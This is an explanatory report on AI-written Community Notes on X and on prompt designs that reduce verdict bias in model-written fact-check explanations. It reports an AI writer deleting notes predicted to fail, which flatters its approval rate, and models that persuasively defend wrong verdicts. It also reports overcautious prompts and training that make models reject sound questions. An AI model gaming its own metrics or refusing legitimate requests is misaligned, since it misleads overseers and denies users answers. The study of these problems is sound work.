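Li and Bakker's program decides whether a note is needed before writing one. First, Grok searches the web and X. It is prompted to determine whether the post is misleading and to find sources that refute or confirm it. A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the results and either writes a note, decides that none is needed, or reports that there isn't enough evidence. It is instructed to choose "no note needed" when in doubt. It decided that 29.0% of posts needed no note and that 6.9% had too little evidence.

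Only the remaining posts reach the writing step, where GPT-5-mini receives a new prompt. In this prompt, the purpose of the note is to "explain why the post is misleading", and the only allowed output is a finished note. The last step therefore uses a verdict-stating prompt, and any doubt the model had when it decided to write is lost. This is less risky than explaining a label from an unknown classifier, because the verdict comes from an open question about the same evidence. But if the decision step gets a post wrong, the model cannot report the error in the writing step.

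Li and Bakker also examined the posts their program skipped. Of the posts it judged not to need a note, 38.55% received notes from people, and X showed a human note on 7.76%. For posts it skipped because there was too little evidence, the figures were 45.09% and 12.22%. X showed 240 human notes on the 1,597 posts that the program did write about, so at most 15% of those posts had one. The decision step apparently separated the posts somewhat, but not sharply.

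The program sometimes found no evidence because its search had failed. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts that it had skipped for lack of evidence.

The program also made the opposite mistake of writing notes that weren't needed. Raters who don't find a note fully helpful can tick reasons. On posts with both kinds of note, raters marked the AI note as not needed in an average of 36.6% of these critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the program took a joke or an opinion literally. Critical raters called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% and 22.6%).

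### Seven months of AI notes

In R Street's data, X showed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, which seems to contradict Li and Bakker. The results probably differ because R Street counted human notes on any post, including obscure posts that few raters see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18.02% of human notes, about twice R Street's rate. Much of the apparent advantage of AI writers could therefore come from the posts they receive. Other AI writers may also have been better than Li and Bakker's.

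R Street prefers to measure the share of notes approved among those that received a final rating, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. This measure leaves out notes still waiting for ratings, so it covered only about a fifth of AI notes. A writer can also raise its share by deleting notes that are getting poor ratings. By June 2026, the Community Writer was checking its ratings every minute and deleting notes it predicted would fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the share of its notes that raters reject.

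Raters said the note was not needed in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one of R Street's examples, an AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion at the conference, not the person's location. A note like this can have every fact right and still be wrong in its verdict that the post is misleading.

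R Street also reports that AI writers tagged 39.4% of their notes as being about manipulated media, while people tagged 13.3% of theirs, and suggests that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered images and video. Li and Bakker's results give little support to this suggestion. Their AI writer had almost no advantage in ratings on posts about AI-generated content, though they point out that it lacked specialised detection tools. AI writers might also use the tag more often because they suspect manipulation too readily.

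### A wrong note that spread anyway

In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video on X of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly said the video was from 2017. The BBC and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, confirmed that the video showed that month's protest.

The system worked as intended, since the note never received enough support to be shown. But contributors can see proposed notes, and CJR reports that screenshots of this one spread and became the basis for a post by Senator Ted Cruz, since deleted, and for public accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its coverage. The program later corrected its mistake. Its account was the top contributor to Community Notes that autumn, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

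In this real case, an AI writer argued that an accurate post was misleading. The case doesn't show that the suspicion attached to the post caused the error, because outsiders don't know how the program was prompted. A bad search or confusion with older footage could have produced the same note. CJR found other errors that probably came from outdated training data. One note placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called Trump a private citizen. Raters kept both from being shown.

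### What helpfulness ratings measure

X shows a note only after people with different political views have rated it helpful. This makes partisan notes less likely to succeed, and some evidence suggests that it favours accurate ones. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Both studies predate AI writers, and the first covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

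Ratings are weaker evidence about any single verdict. Raters who disagree about politics can still share a mistaken belief, and they may trust a fluent note without opening its source. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing readers the source did not reliably protect them from a wrong explanation. Raters may also give an accurate note a low rating because it is unnecessary, badly written or about a joke.

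Developers are also starting to train AI writers on these ratings. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful. The program generates up to three drafts from each model, selects the best with a tool that predicts how raters will react, and uses another model to discard drafts that are unlikely to be shown. If this works, the notes will become more persuasive whether or not they become more accurate. Mistakes could also become harder to spot, as they did after the preference training that Zhu and colleagues studied, and a high approval rate would then be weaker evidence of accuracy than it was for human notes. Miller and colleagues report approval, speed and volume, but did not have anyone check the notes for accuracy.

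Written feedback is more informative than a rating, because it can dispute the verdict directly. Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to some AI drafts, which a model then revises. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Helpfulness scores improved most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But too few people take part, and X shows these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone.

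### Rejected and unwritten notes

To find out how often AI writers wrongly call a post misleading, researchers would need to know what the writers do with accurate posts. Notes that X shows can't answer this, since raters have already removed many of the mistakes. Miller and colleagues provide some of the missing data for the Community Writer in June 2026:

| | Broadest feed | Narrowest feed |
|---|---|---|
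| Posts given to the writing models | 116,599 | 8,613 |
| Posts for which they drafted a note | 76,787 (65.9%) | 6,938 (80.6%) |
| Posts with a submitted note, as a share of those with a draft | 8,981 (11.7%) | 1,969 (28.4%) |
| Posts with a shown note, as a share of those with a submitted note | 946 (10.5%) | 206 (10.5%) |

Both models could decline to write a note if a post needed no context or if they lacked good sources. They still drafted notes for most posts, and later filters discarded most of those drafts. The models may have declined more often than the table suggests, because a post may have counted as drafted even if only one of up to six attempts produced a note.

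The models drafted notes most often in the narrowest feed, where users had expressed the most suspicion. Those posts may have been more misleading, or the users' suggested sources may have influenced the models. The totals fit either explanation. The broadest feed is also not a random sample, because the program had first removed posts that seemed unlikely to earn a note.

Independent fact-checkers could judge a random sample of posts from the feeds, including those for which the models wrote nothing. Their count of misleading posts would set a minimum for the number of mistaken verdicts, without anyone having to judge the notes. For example, Li and Bakker's program chose to write about 64 of every 100 posts it received. If 43 of every 100 were misleading, at least 21 of the program's notes would be about posts that were not misleading, even if it caught all 43. This is only an illustration,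 because the 43 is borrowed from GPT-4.1's average score on other posts, and later checks removed some of the program's notes.

Publishing rejected drafts, along with the prompts and the reason for each rejection, would show whether errors began with the verdict or the explanation. If most rejected drafts disputed accurate posts, the models were too likely to judge a post misleading. If most were about misleading posts but used poor sources, the verdicts were sound and the problem was in the explanations.

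At least one developer publishes information about the posts an AI writer leaves without a note. Alex Mahadevan runs an AI writer that covers only US politics, and his page *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* counts the posts that drop out at each stage, gives reasons, and lists recent posts for which the program decided not to write a note. Anyone can check whether those decisions were right. For example, the program is supposed to write nothing when it finds a fact-check on a related topic that doesn't address the post's claim. X's public data on AI writers start with the submitted note, so they don't include the accurate posts that a model correctly left alone.

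## Prompt and system designs that reduce the bias

The simplest way to stop a stated verdict from biasing an explanation is to leave the verdict out. Suppose a classifier has wrongly labelled the claim that the Sphinx is west of the Nile "false". A developer could ignore that label and use an open prompt:

```
Claim: The Great Sphinx of Giza lies west of the Nile.
Evidence: [passages]
List what the evidence shows for and against the claim.
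Then choose a verdict (true, false, partly true, or not
enough evidence) and explain your choice.
```

This prompt contains no assumptions about the Sphinx, and it includes a verdict for claims that are only partly right. The drawback is that mistakes in the verdict now come from the model instead of the classifier.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, made a comparison that gives some idea of this cost. They had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, explain claims from the fact-checking site Snopes with and without the correct verdict in the prompt. Ten volunteers rated the explanations of 30 claims from 1 to 5:

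| What ChatGPT received | Soundness | Informativeness | Misleadingness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and correct verdict | 3.89 | 3.61 | 1.47 |
| Claim and web reports, no verdict | 3.38 | 3.22 | 2.22 |
| Claim only | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Giving the model a correct verdict without evidence produced better explanations than giving it a set of reports without a verdict. But the stated verdict was always correct, which is not true of any real source, and GPT-3.5 was poor at choosing verdicts itself. A newer model would probably narrow the gap.

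A developer can also run the open prompt as a check and send any disagreement with the stated verdict to an editor. Suppose that every claim is either true or false, that the open prompt gets 73% of verdicts right, and that its mistakes are independent of those made by whoever or whatever supplied the stated verdict. If a professional supplies 1,000 verdicts and 95% are right, the model will dispute about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and 257 of the 950 right ones. The editor would have to reread 294 verdicts to find 37 errors. If the 1,000 verdicts came from a classifier that is right 75% of the time, the editor would reread 385 and find about 183 errors. A disputed verdict is therefore much more likely to be wrong if it came from the classifier than if it came from the professional. The check would catch fewer of the classifier's errors if the model and the classifier had read the same misleading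 passages.

### Permission to object

An exit option keeps the verdict in the prompt but tells the model what to do if the verdict looks wrong:

```
Claim: The Great Sphinx of Giza lies west of the Nile.
Evidence: [passages]
Proposed verdict: False
If the evidence supports this verdict, explain why.
If the evidence contradicts it, reply "Verdict disputed"
and quote the passage that conflicts with it.
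If the evidence does not settle the matter, reply
"Not enough evidence".
```

In the drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues, explicitly allowing GPT-4 to refuse raised its refusals from 0 to 32 out of 50. The experiment included no legitimate requests, so it didn't measure how many of those GPT-4 would also have refused.

Wang and colleagues (not the team that tested ChatGPT on Snopes claims) measured both effects in their study of false presuppositions. In one prompt, they told the model to look for errors first, to "reject the question or request and point out the errors" if it found any, and otherwise to do as asked. They tested this prompt on 100 questions about cancer that contained a false presupposition and 100 that did not.

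Gemini 3 Flash corrected 54 of the false presuppositions with this instruction, compared with 29 when it simply answered. But it also wrongly challenged 27 of the 100 sound questions, compared with none without the instruction. Permission to object only helps a model that notices the error, and smaller models gained much less. Qwen2.5 7B went from 1 correction to 7, Llama 3 8B went from 3 to 12, and Gemma 4 E4B stayed at 4.

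A language model wrote these questions and experts checked them. The prompts in this comparison contained no evidence, whereas a fact-checking prompt usually supplies passages, which should make a wrong verdict easier to notice. The exit option also needs neutral wording, unlike the refusal code "I_AM_WEAK" in the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues. The software must pass objections to a person instead of rerunning the prompt until the model complies.

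### Writing both explanations, then choosing

Instead of waiting for a model to notice a bad argument, a system can commission an argument for each verdict and compare them. The Snopes ratings above come from the paper that introduced such a system, L-Defense. It works in three steps:

1. The system splits web reports about the claim into sentences. A small trained model scores each sentence for how strongly it suggests that the claim is true, and again for how strongly it suggests that the claim is false. The system keeps the ten best sentences for each side.
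2. A large model, either ChatGPT or Llama 2 7B, receives the same prompt twice. One copy contains the verdict "true" and the sentences that favour it, and the other contains "false" and the opposing sentences. Both ask for a short rationale for the given verdict.
3. A second small model, trained on claims with known verdicts, reads the claim and both explanations and chooses a verdict. The user sees the matching explanation, or both if the choice is "half true".

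The second step of L-Defense uses a prompt that states a verdict and gives no exit option, so the method doesn't remove the bias from either explanation. It relies on the case for the wrong verdict being weaker and on the classifier detecting the difference.

The accuracy scores here are *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On 200 Snopes claims with three possible verdicts, L-Defense scored 61.2 out of 100. ChatGPT scored 44.4 with an open prompt that contained only the claim, and 39.3 when it also received all the reports. On PolitiFact claims with six possible verdicts, L-Defense scored about 31 and ChatGPT 25.1 at best.

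The L-Defense scores are the best of ten runs, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) reran the Llama 2 version in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, and it scored 56 on the Snopes claims instead of 60.

### The 2026 successor

G-Defense, an April 2026 system from the same team, uses GPT-3.5 to argue for and against each part of a claim and to list which parts depend on which others. For each part, it retrieves the five most similar sentences from the reports and, unlike L-Defense, uses the same sentences for both explanations. The prompt for each explanation states a verdict but tells GPT-3.5 not to repeat it. A trained classifier, Flan-T5-large, then takes all of this as input and chooses a verdict for the whole claim. The instruction not to repeat the verdict is meant to make the classifier rely on the argument instead of the label.

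G-Defense averaged 64.3 on the Snopes claims over three runs and 31.6 on the PolitiFact claims. Both papers also report what happened on the Snopes claims when the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Version | L-Defense (Llama 2) | G-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.1 | 65.7 |
| No evidence in the explanation prompts | 52.5 | 55.8 |
| No verdict in the explanation prompts | 56.0 | 55.9 |
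| Claim not split into parts | does not apply | 56.1 |
| Untrained GPT-3.5 makes the final choice | 29.7 | 47.7 |

Both systems scored lower when their prompts didn't state a verdict. L-Defense lost about four points, which could be chance with only 200 claims. G-Defense lost ten, but the version without verdicts also wrote one explanation for each part instead of two, so the missing second explanation may account for the drop. Still, assigning a verdict seems useful when the system also assigns the opposite one.

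The last row matters most to a developer who wants to use only prompts. Without a trained classifier, L-Defense did about as badly as guessing among three verdicts. Training the classifier requires claims that people have already checked, and the two datasets supplied 1,612 and 10,065 of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that after training, G-Defense costs about $0.004 per claim at GPT-3.5's prices. It also gets slower as the number of parts grows.

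The final prompt in G-Defense gives GPT-3.5 the classifier's verdict and instructs it to label each part of the claim and write a summary. This is a weakness because the verdict is wrong for roughly a third of the Snopes claims. A wrong verdict can distort the labels as well as the summary, although Wang and colleagues argue that the labels remain useful to readers even when the overall verdict is wrong. A separate model could label the parts without being given the verdict, which would make any conflict with the classifier visible.

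### Consolidating the evidence on each side

Kumar and colleagues use a similar design but have the large model sort the evidence. It labels every sentence as supporting or refuting the claim, writes one explanation from each group, and passes both to a small classifier trained to choose the verdict. This method can use all the sentences, whereas L-Defense keeps only the top-scoring ones.

With explanations by Llama, the best classifiers scored 88 on the Snopes claims and 54 on the PolitiFact claims, much higher than L-Defense and G-Defense. But the scores depend heavily on which model writes the explanations. On the Snopes claims, the same kind of classifier scored 83 with explanations by Mistral, 71 with Qwen and only 49 with Gemma. Gemma's explanations added almost nothing, since a classifier that saw the claim alone scored 46.

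Llama may also have read the original Snopes articles during training. If so, some of the score of 88 comes from Llama's memory of those articles, which the classifier extracted from the explanations. Tests on claims newer than the model would settle this. Gains on other collections were mostly smaller. For example, on a collection in 25 languages, the method raised the best earlier score from 42 to 46.

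When a claim had no evidence on one side, the large model wrote that side's explanation from what it had learned in training. A model is most likely to make things up in this situation, and a plainly true or plainly false claim will often have no good evidence on the other side.

Kumar and colleagues also removed each explanation in turn:

| What the classifier received | Snopes claims | PolitiFact claims |
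|---|---|---|
| Claim and both explanations | 88 | 54 |
| Claim and supporting explanation | 80 | 49 |
| Claim and refuting explanation | 77 | 37 |
| Claim only | 46 | 24 |

The third row resembles a system that always asks why the claim is false. The classifier in that row did worse than one given both explanations, but far better than one given neither, so a one-sided argument must contain signs of whether it is right. A publisher that already uses prompts that state the verdict could train a classifier to look for those signs and flag doubtful drafts.

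### Whether a good argument for the wrong side misleads the chooser

These systems fail if the wrong explanation is as convincing as the right one. For L-Defense, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the soundness of the "true" and "false" explanations for each Snopes claim. The wrong explanations scored only slightly lower on average. For false claims, the right explanation averaged 4.21 out of 5 and the wrong one 3.88; for true claims, the averages were 4.45 and 3.92.

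Some explanations were easy to dismiss. One false claim was that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi on impeachment. When asked why this was true, ChatGPT said that Pelosi had called Amy Coney Barrett an "illegitimate Supreme Court justice", and concluded from their disagreement that the court had ruled against her. L-Defense correctly chose "false".

L-Defense got another claim wrong, that a Harvard study had proved Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Snopes had rated this half true, because some software updates did slow phones with worn batteries. The explanation for "true" relied mostly on Harvard's reputation, and the one for "false" relied on the objection that the supplied sentences were irrelevant. Neither mentioned the batteries, so even a perfect judge of arguments would have struggled to reach the right verdict. Wang and colleagues trace most of L-Defense's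 errors to poor evidence of this kind.

Large models that have had no training for the choice are easier to mislead. Kumar and colleagues asked five of them for verdicts on the Snopes claims, first from the raw evidence and then from the two explanations:

| Model | From raw evidence | From the two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 43 |
| Llama | 54 | 35 |
| Falcon | 54 | 37 |
| Mistral | 53 | 43 |
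| Gemma | 40 | 24 |

All five did worse with the explanations. A likely reason is that each side's text presents its case as settled, whereas the raw sentences show how much evidence there is and how directly it bears on the claim.

A trained classifier does better because it has been trained on many examples of weak cases, but it may have learned patterns specific to one writing model. For example, GPT-3.5 often revealed that a case was weak by writing that nothing in the evidence supported the claim. A stronger model might not do this, and GPT-5.1 wrote some of the most misleading arguments in the tests by Nikeghbal and colleagues. A developer who upgrades the writing model should therefore retrain the classifier and test it again.

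### Checking the presupposition first

An approach that takes fewer resources is to have the model check what the request takes for granted before it answers. Most such methods have the model list the presuppositions, mark each as true or false, and then correct the false ones in its reply. Many of these methods work poorly because the model is weak at fact-checking and rejects true presuppositions that it can't confirm.

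Wang and colleagues measured how this affected both the checks and the final answers. The table gives their results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without supplied documents or web search. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Share of false presuppositions needed to beat answering directly |
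|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 97% | 13% |
| List presuppositions, then write feedback on the question | 88% | 62% | 39% |
| Exit option | 54% | 73% | 52% |
| Prompt tuned on false presuppositions only | 97% | 25% | 52% |
| List presuppositions, then check each one | 57% | 68% | 53% |
| Ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 60% |

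To get the last column, let *G* be the gain in corrections and *L* the loss in normal answers, both compared with answering directly. If a share *f* of the questions contain a false presupposition, the method gives more good answers when

*G* × *f* > *L* × (1 − *f*)

so *f* has to be above *L* / (*G* + *L*). This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the presuppositions were verdicts from a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time, only the prompt tuned on both kinds of question would be worth using. For a professional who is wrong 5% of the time, none would be.

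An automatic search produced the tuned prompts. A model read the replies to a starting prompt, described their faults, and proposed new wording, and the search kept the versions that scored best. When the search used only questions with false presuppositions, it produced a prompt that made Gemini object to almost everything. Adding questions without false presuppositions nearly removed that problem. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies in both the search and the final evaluation, so the tuning may have fitted the prompts to that judge as well as to the task.

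Training a model to correct mistakes can also make it reject sound questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on cancer questions with false presuppositions and on sound questions from a general science collection. The trained model corrected 89 of 100 false presuppositions about cancer, but it also rejected all 100 sound questions. It had probably learned that questions about cancer contain mistakes. A developer who trains a model to dispute wrong verdicts needs training examples of both right and wrong verdicts on the same subjects.

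The result also depends on what the checker can look up. When Gemini had web search, asking whether the question contained a false assumption corrected only 28% of the errors but left 99% of the sound questions alone. These results were similar to those from answering directly, whereas without search the method had produced objections to nearly every question.

For a fact-check, the main presupposition to check is the verdict, so the checker has to repeat the fact-check. The wording of the question then matters, because a checker may tend to answer "false" when it is uncertain. Suppose a classifier has wrongly labeled the statement "The Sphinx is west of the Nile" false. Given that statement, such a checker will also answer "false" and confirm the mistake. Given "It is false that the Sphinx is west of the Nile", it may answer "false" again and so dispute the verdict. A developer could ask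 about both statements and treat matching answers as a sign that the checker is uncertain. Nobody appears to have tested this on fact-checks.

### Asking the question the other way round

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reduced framing effects by having a model consider the opposite wording. The model answers the original question, then rewrites it in the opposite framing. For example, it might turn a question about whether men are more rational than women into one about whether women are more emotional than men. It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair answer, and revises its first reply. The process takes four calls to the model.

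Tests of DeFrame measured social bias in eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, DeFrame cut the difference between positive and negative framings by 92% on average. It helped less with free text, which is closer to an explanation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful replies fell from 4.7% to 1.7%, and the gap between framings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Having the model revise its reply, without any reframing, accounted for more than half of the drop in harmful replies and a little under half of the drop in the gap.

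DeFrame would need changes before it could help with verdicts. It relies on the two wordings meaning roughly the same thing, so that the answers should match, while "Explain why the claim is true" and "Explain why the claim is false" should get different answers. The multiple-choice questions also left out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" was always correct and extra caution could only help. Most fact-checks do have an answer, and for those, "not enough evidence" would be a mistake.

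In a version for fact-checks, the model could draft one explanation for the stated verdict and another for the opposite verdict, note which passages decide between them, and then revise or withdraw the first draft. This leaves the final choice to an untrained model that has just read two arguments, a situation in which the five models tested by Kumar and colleagues did badly. Keeping the original passages in the last prompt might help, but developers should test this before relying on it.

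### A label-swap test for any prompt

To measure how strongly a template biases explanations, a developer can change only the verdict. The procedure below combines parts of several published experiments: Devasier's imposed wrong verdicts, Brown and colleagues' comparison of judgements with and without a note, and Tapwal and colleagues' swapped labels.

1. Collect claims with reliable verdicts, half of them true and half false, and evidence that settles each one. If possible, use claims newer than the model's training data.
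2. Run the template three times for each claim, with the right verdict, the wrong verdict and no verdict. Keep the evidence and all other instructions identical.
3. Have people who don't know the correct verdicts mark whether each reply supports the stated verdict, objects to it or avoids the issue. For the runs with no verdict, they record which verdict the model chose.
4. Count the sentences in each reply that state something the evidence doesn't support.
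5. Compare the compliance rates for right and wrong verdicts, separately for true and false claims.

The ten cases below are invented, including the places, people and results. The number after each result is the count of unsupported sentences.

| Invented claim | Correct verdict | Right verdict stated | Wrong verdict stated | No verdict stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Corrie bridge opened in 1968 | True | Supports, 0 | Supports, 2 | Right, 0 |
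| Tarnholm cut its bus budget last year | True | Supports, 0 | Supports, 3 | Right, 0 |
| More people left Veldane than moved there | True | Supports, 1 | Supports, 1 | Wrong, 1 |
| The Orr dam is taller than the Pell dam | True | Supports, 0 | Objects, 0 | Right, 0 |
| Mayor Lundy voted against the stadium | True | Objects, 0 | Supports, 2 | Wrong, 1 |
| Harl Bay has no hospital | False | Supports, 0 | Objects, 0 | Right, 0 |
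| The Dunmere factory closed in May | False | Supports, 0 | Objects, 0 | Right, 0 |
| Rents in Askelby doubled in a year | False | Supports, 1 | Supports, 2 | Right, 1 |
| Senator Vossel never held local office | False | Supports, 0 | Objects, 0 | Right, 0 |
| Pike Lane School failed its inspection | False | Supports, 0 | Supports, 1 | Right, 0 |

The imaginary model supports 9 of 10 right verdicts and 6 of 10 wrong ones. If 80% of the verdicts are right, the earlier formula shows that a supporting explanation raises the odds that a verdict is right from 4:1 to 6:1, or from 80% to about 86%.

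Wrong verdicts bias the explanation more often when the claim is true. The model's explanation supports "false" for 4 of the 5 true claims, but "true" for only 2 of the 5 false ones. A test set of mostly false claims would have hidden this difference.

Runs with no verdict in the prompt help separate bias from ignorance. In those runs, the model reaches the right verdict on 8 claims, but it defends the wrong verdict on 4 of those 8 when the prompt states it. On the other two claims, it may defend the wrong verdict because of its own mistaken view. Its objection to the right verdict on Mayor Lundy probably comes from the same mistake.

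The six explanations that defend wrong verdicts contain 11 unsupported sentences between them, compared with 2 in the nine that defend right ones. In a real test, a difference this large would be a useful warning sign for editors. The count misses explanations that use only true facts but leave out important ones, so the people marking the replies should also record whether each explanation mentions the strongest passage against its verdict.

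Ten cases illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to judge a template. With 6 out of 10, the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 400 claims, and measuring it separately for true claims would take roughly 400 true claims. Running each prompt several times would show how much of the difference comes from the model's randomness.

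The same test can measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of a remedy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exit option lowers compliance with wrong verdicts from 60% to 20% and with right ones from 90% to 70%. For every 100 verdicts from a classifier that is wrong 25% of the time, the system would defend 10 fewer errors and lose 15 good explanations. For a professional who is wrong 5% of the time, it would defend 2 fewer errors and lose 19 good explanations. An editor who reads every objection can restore the lost explanations, so the drawback is mostly the extra time, but if the software publishes without an editor, those claims go unexplained.
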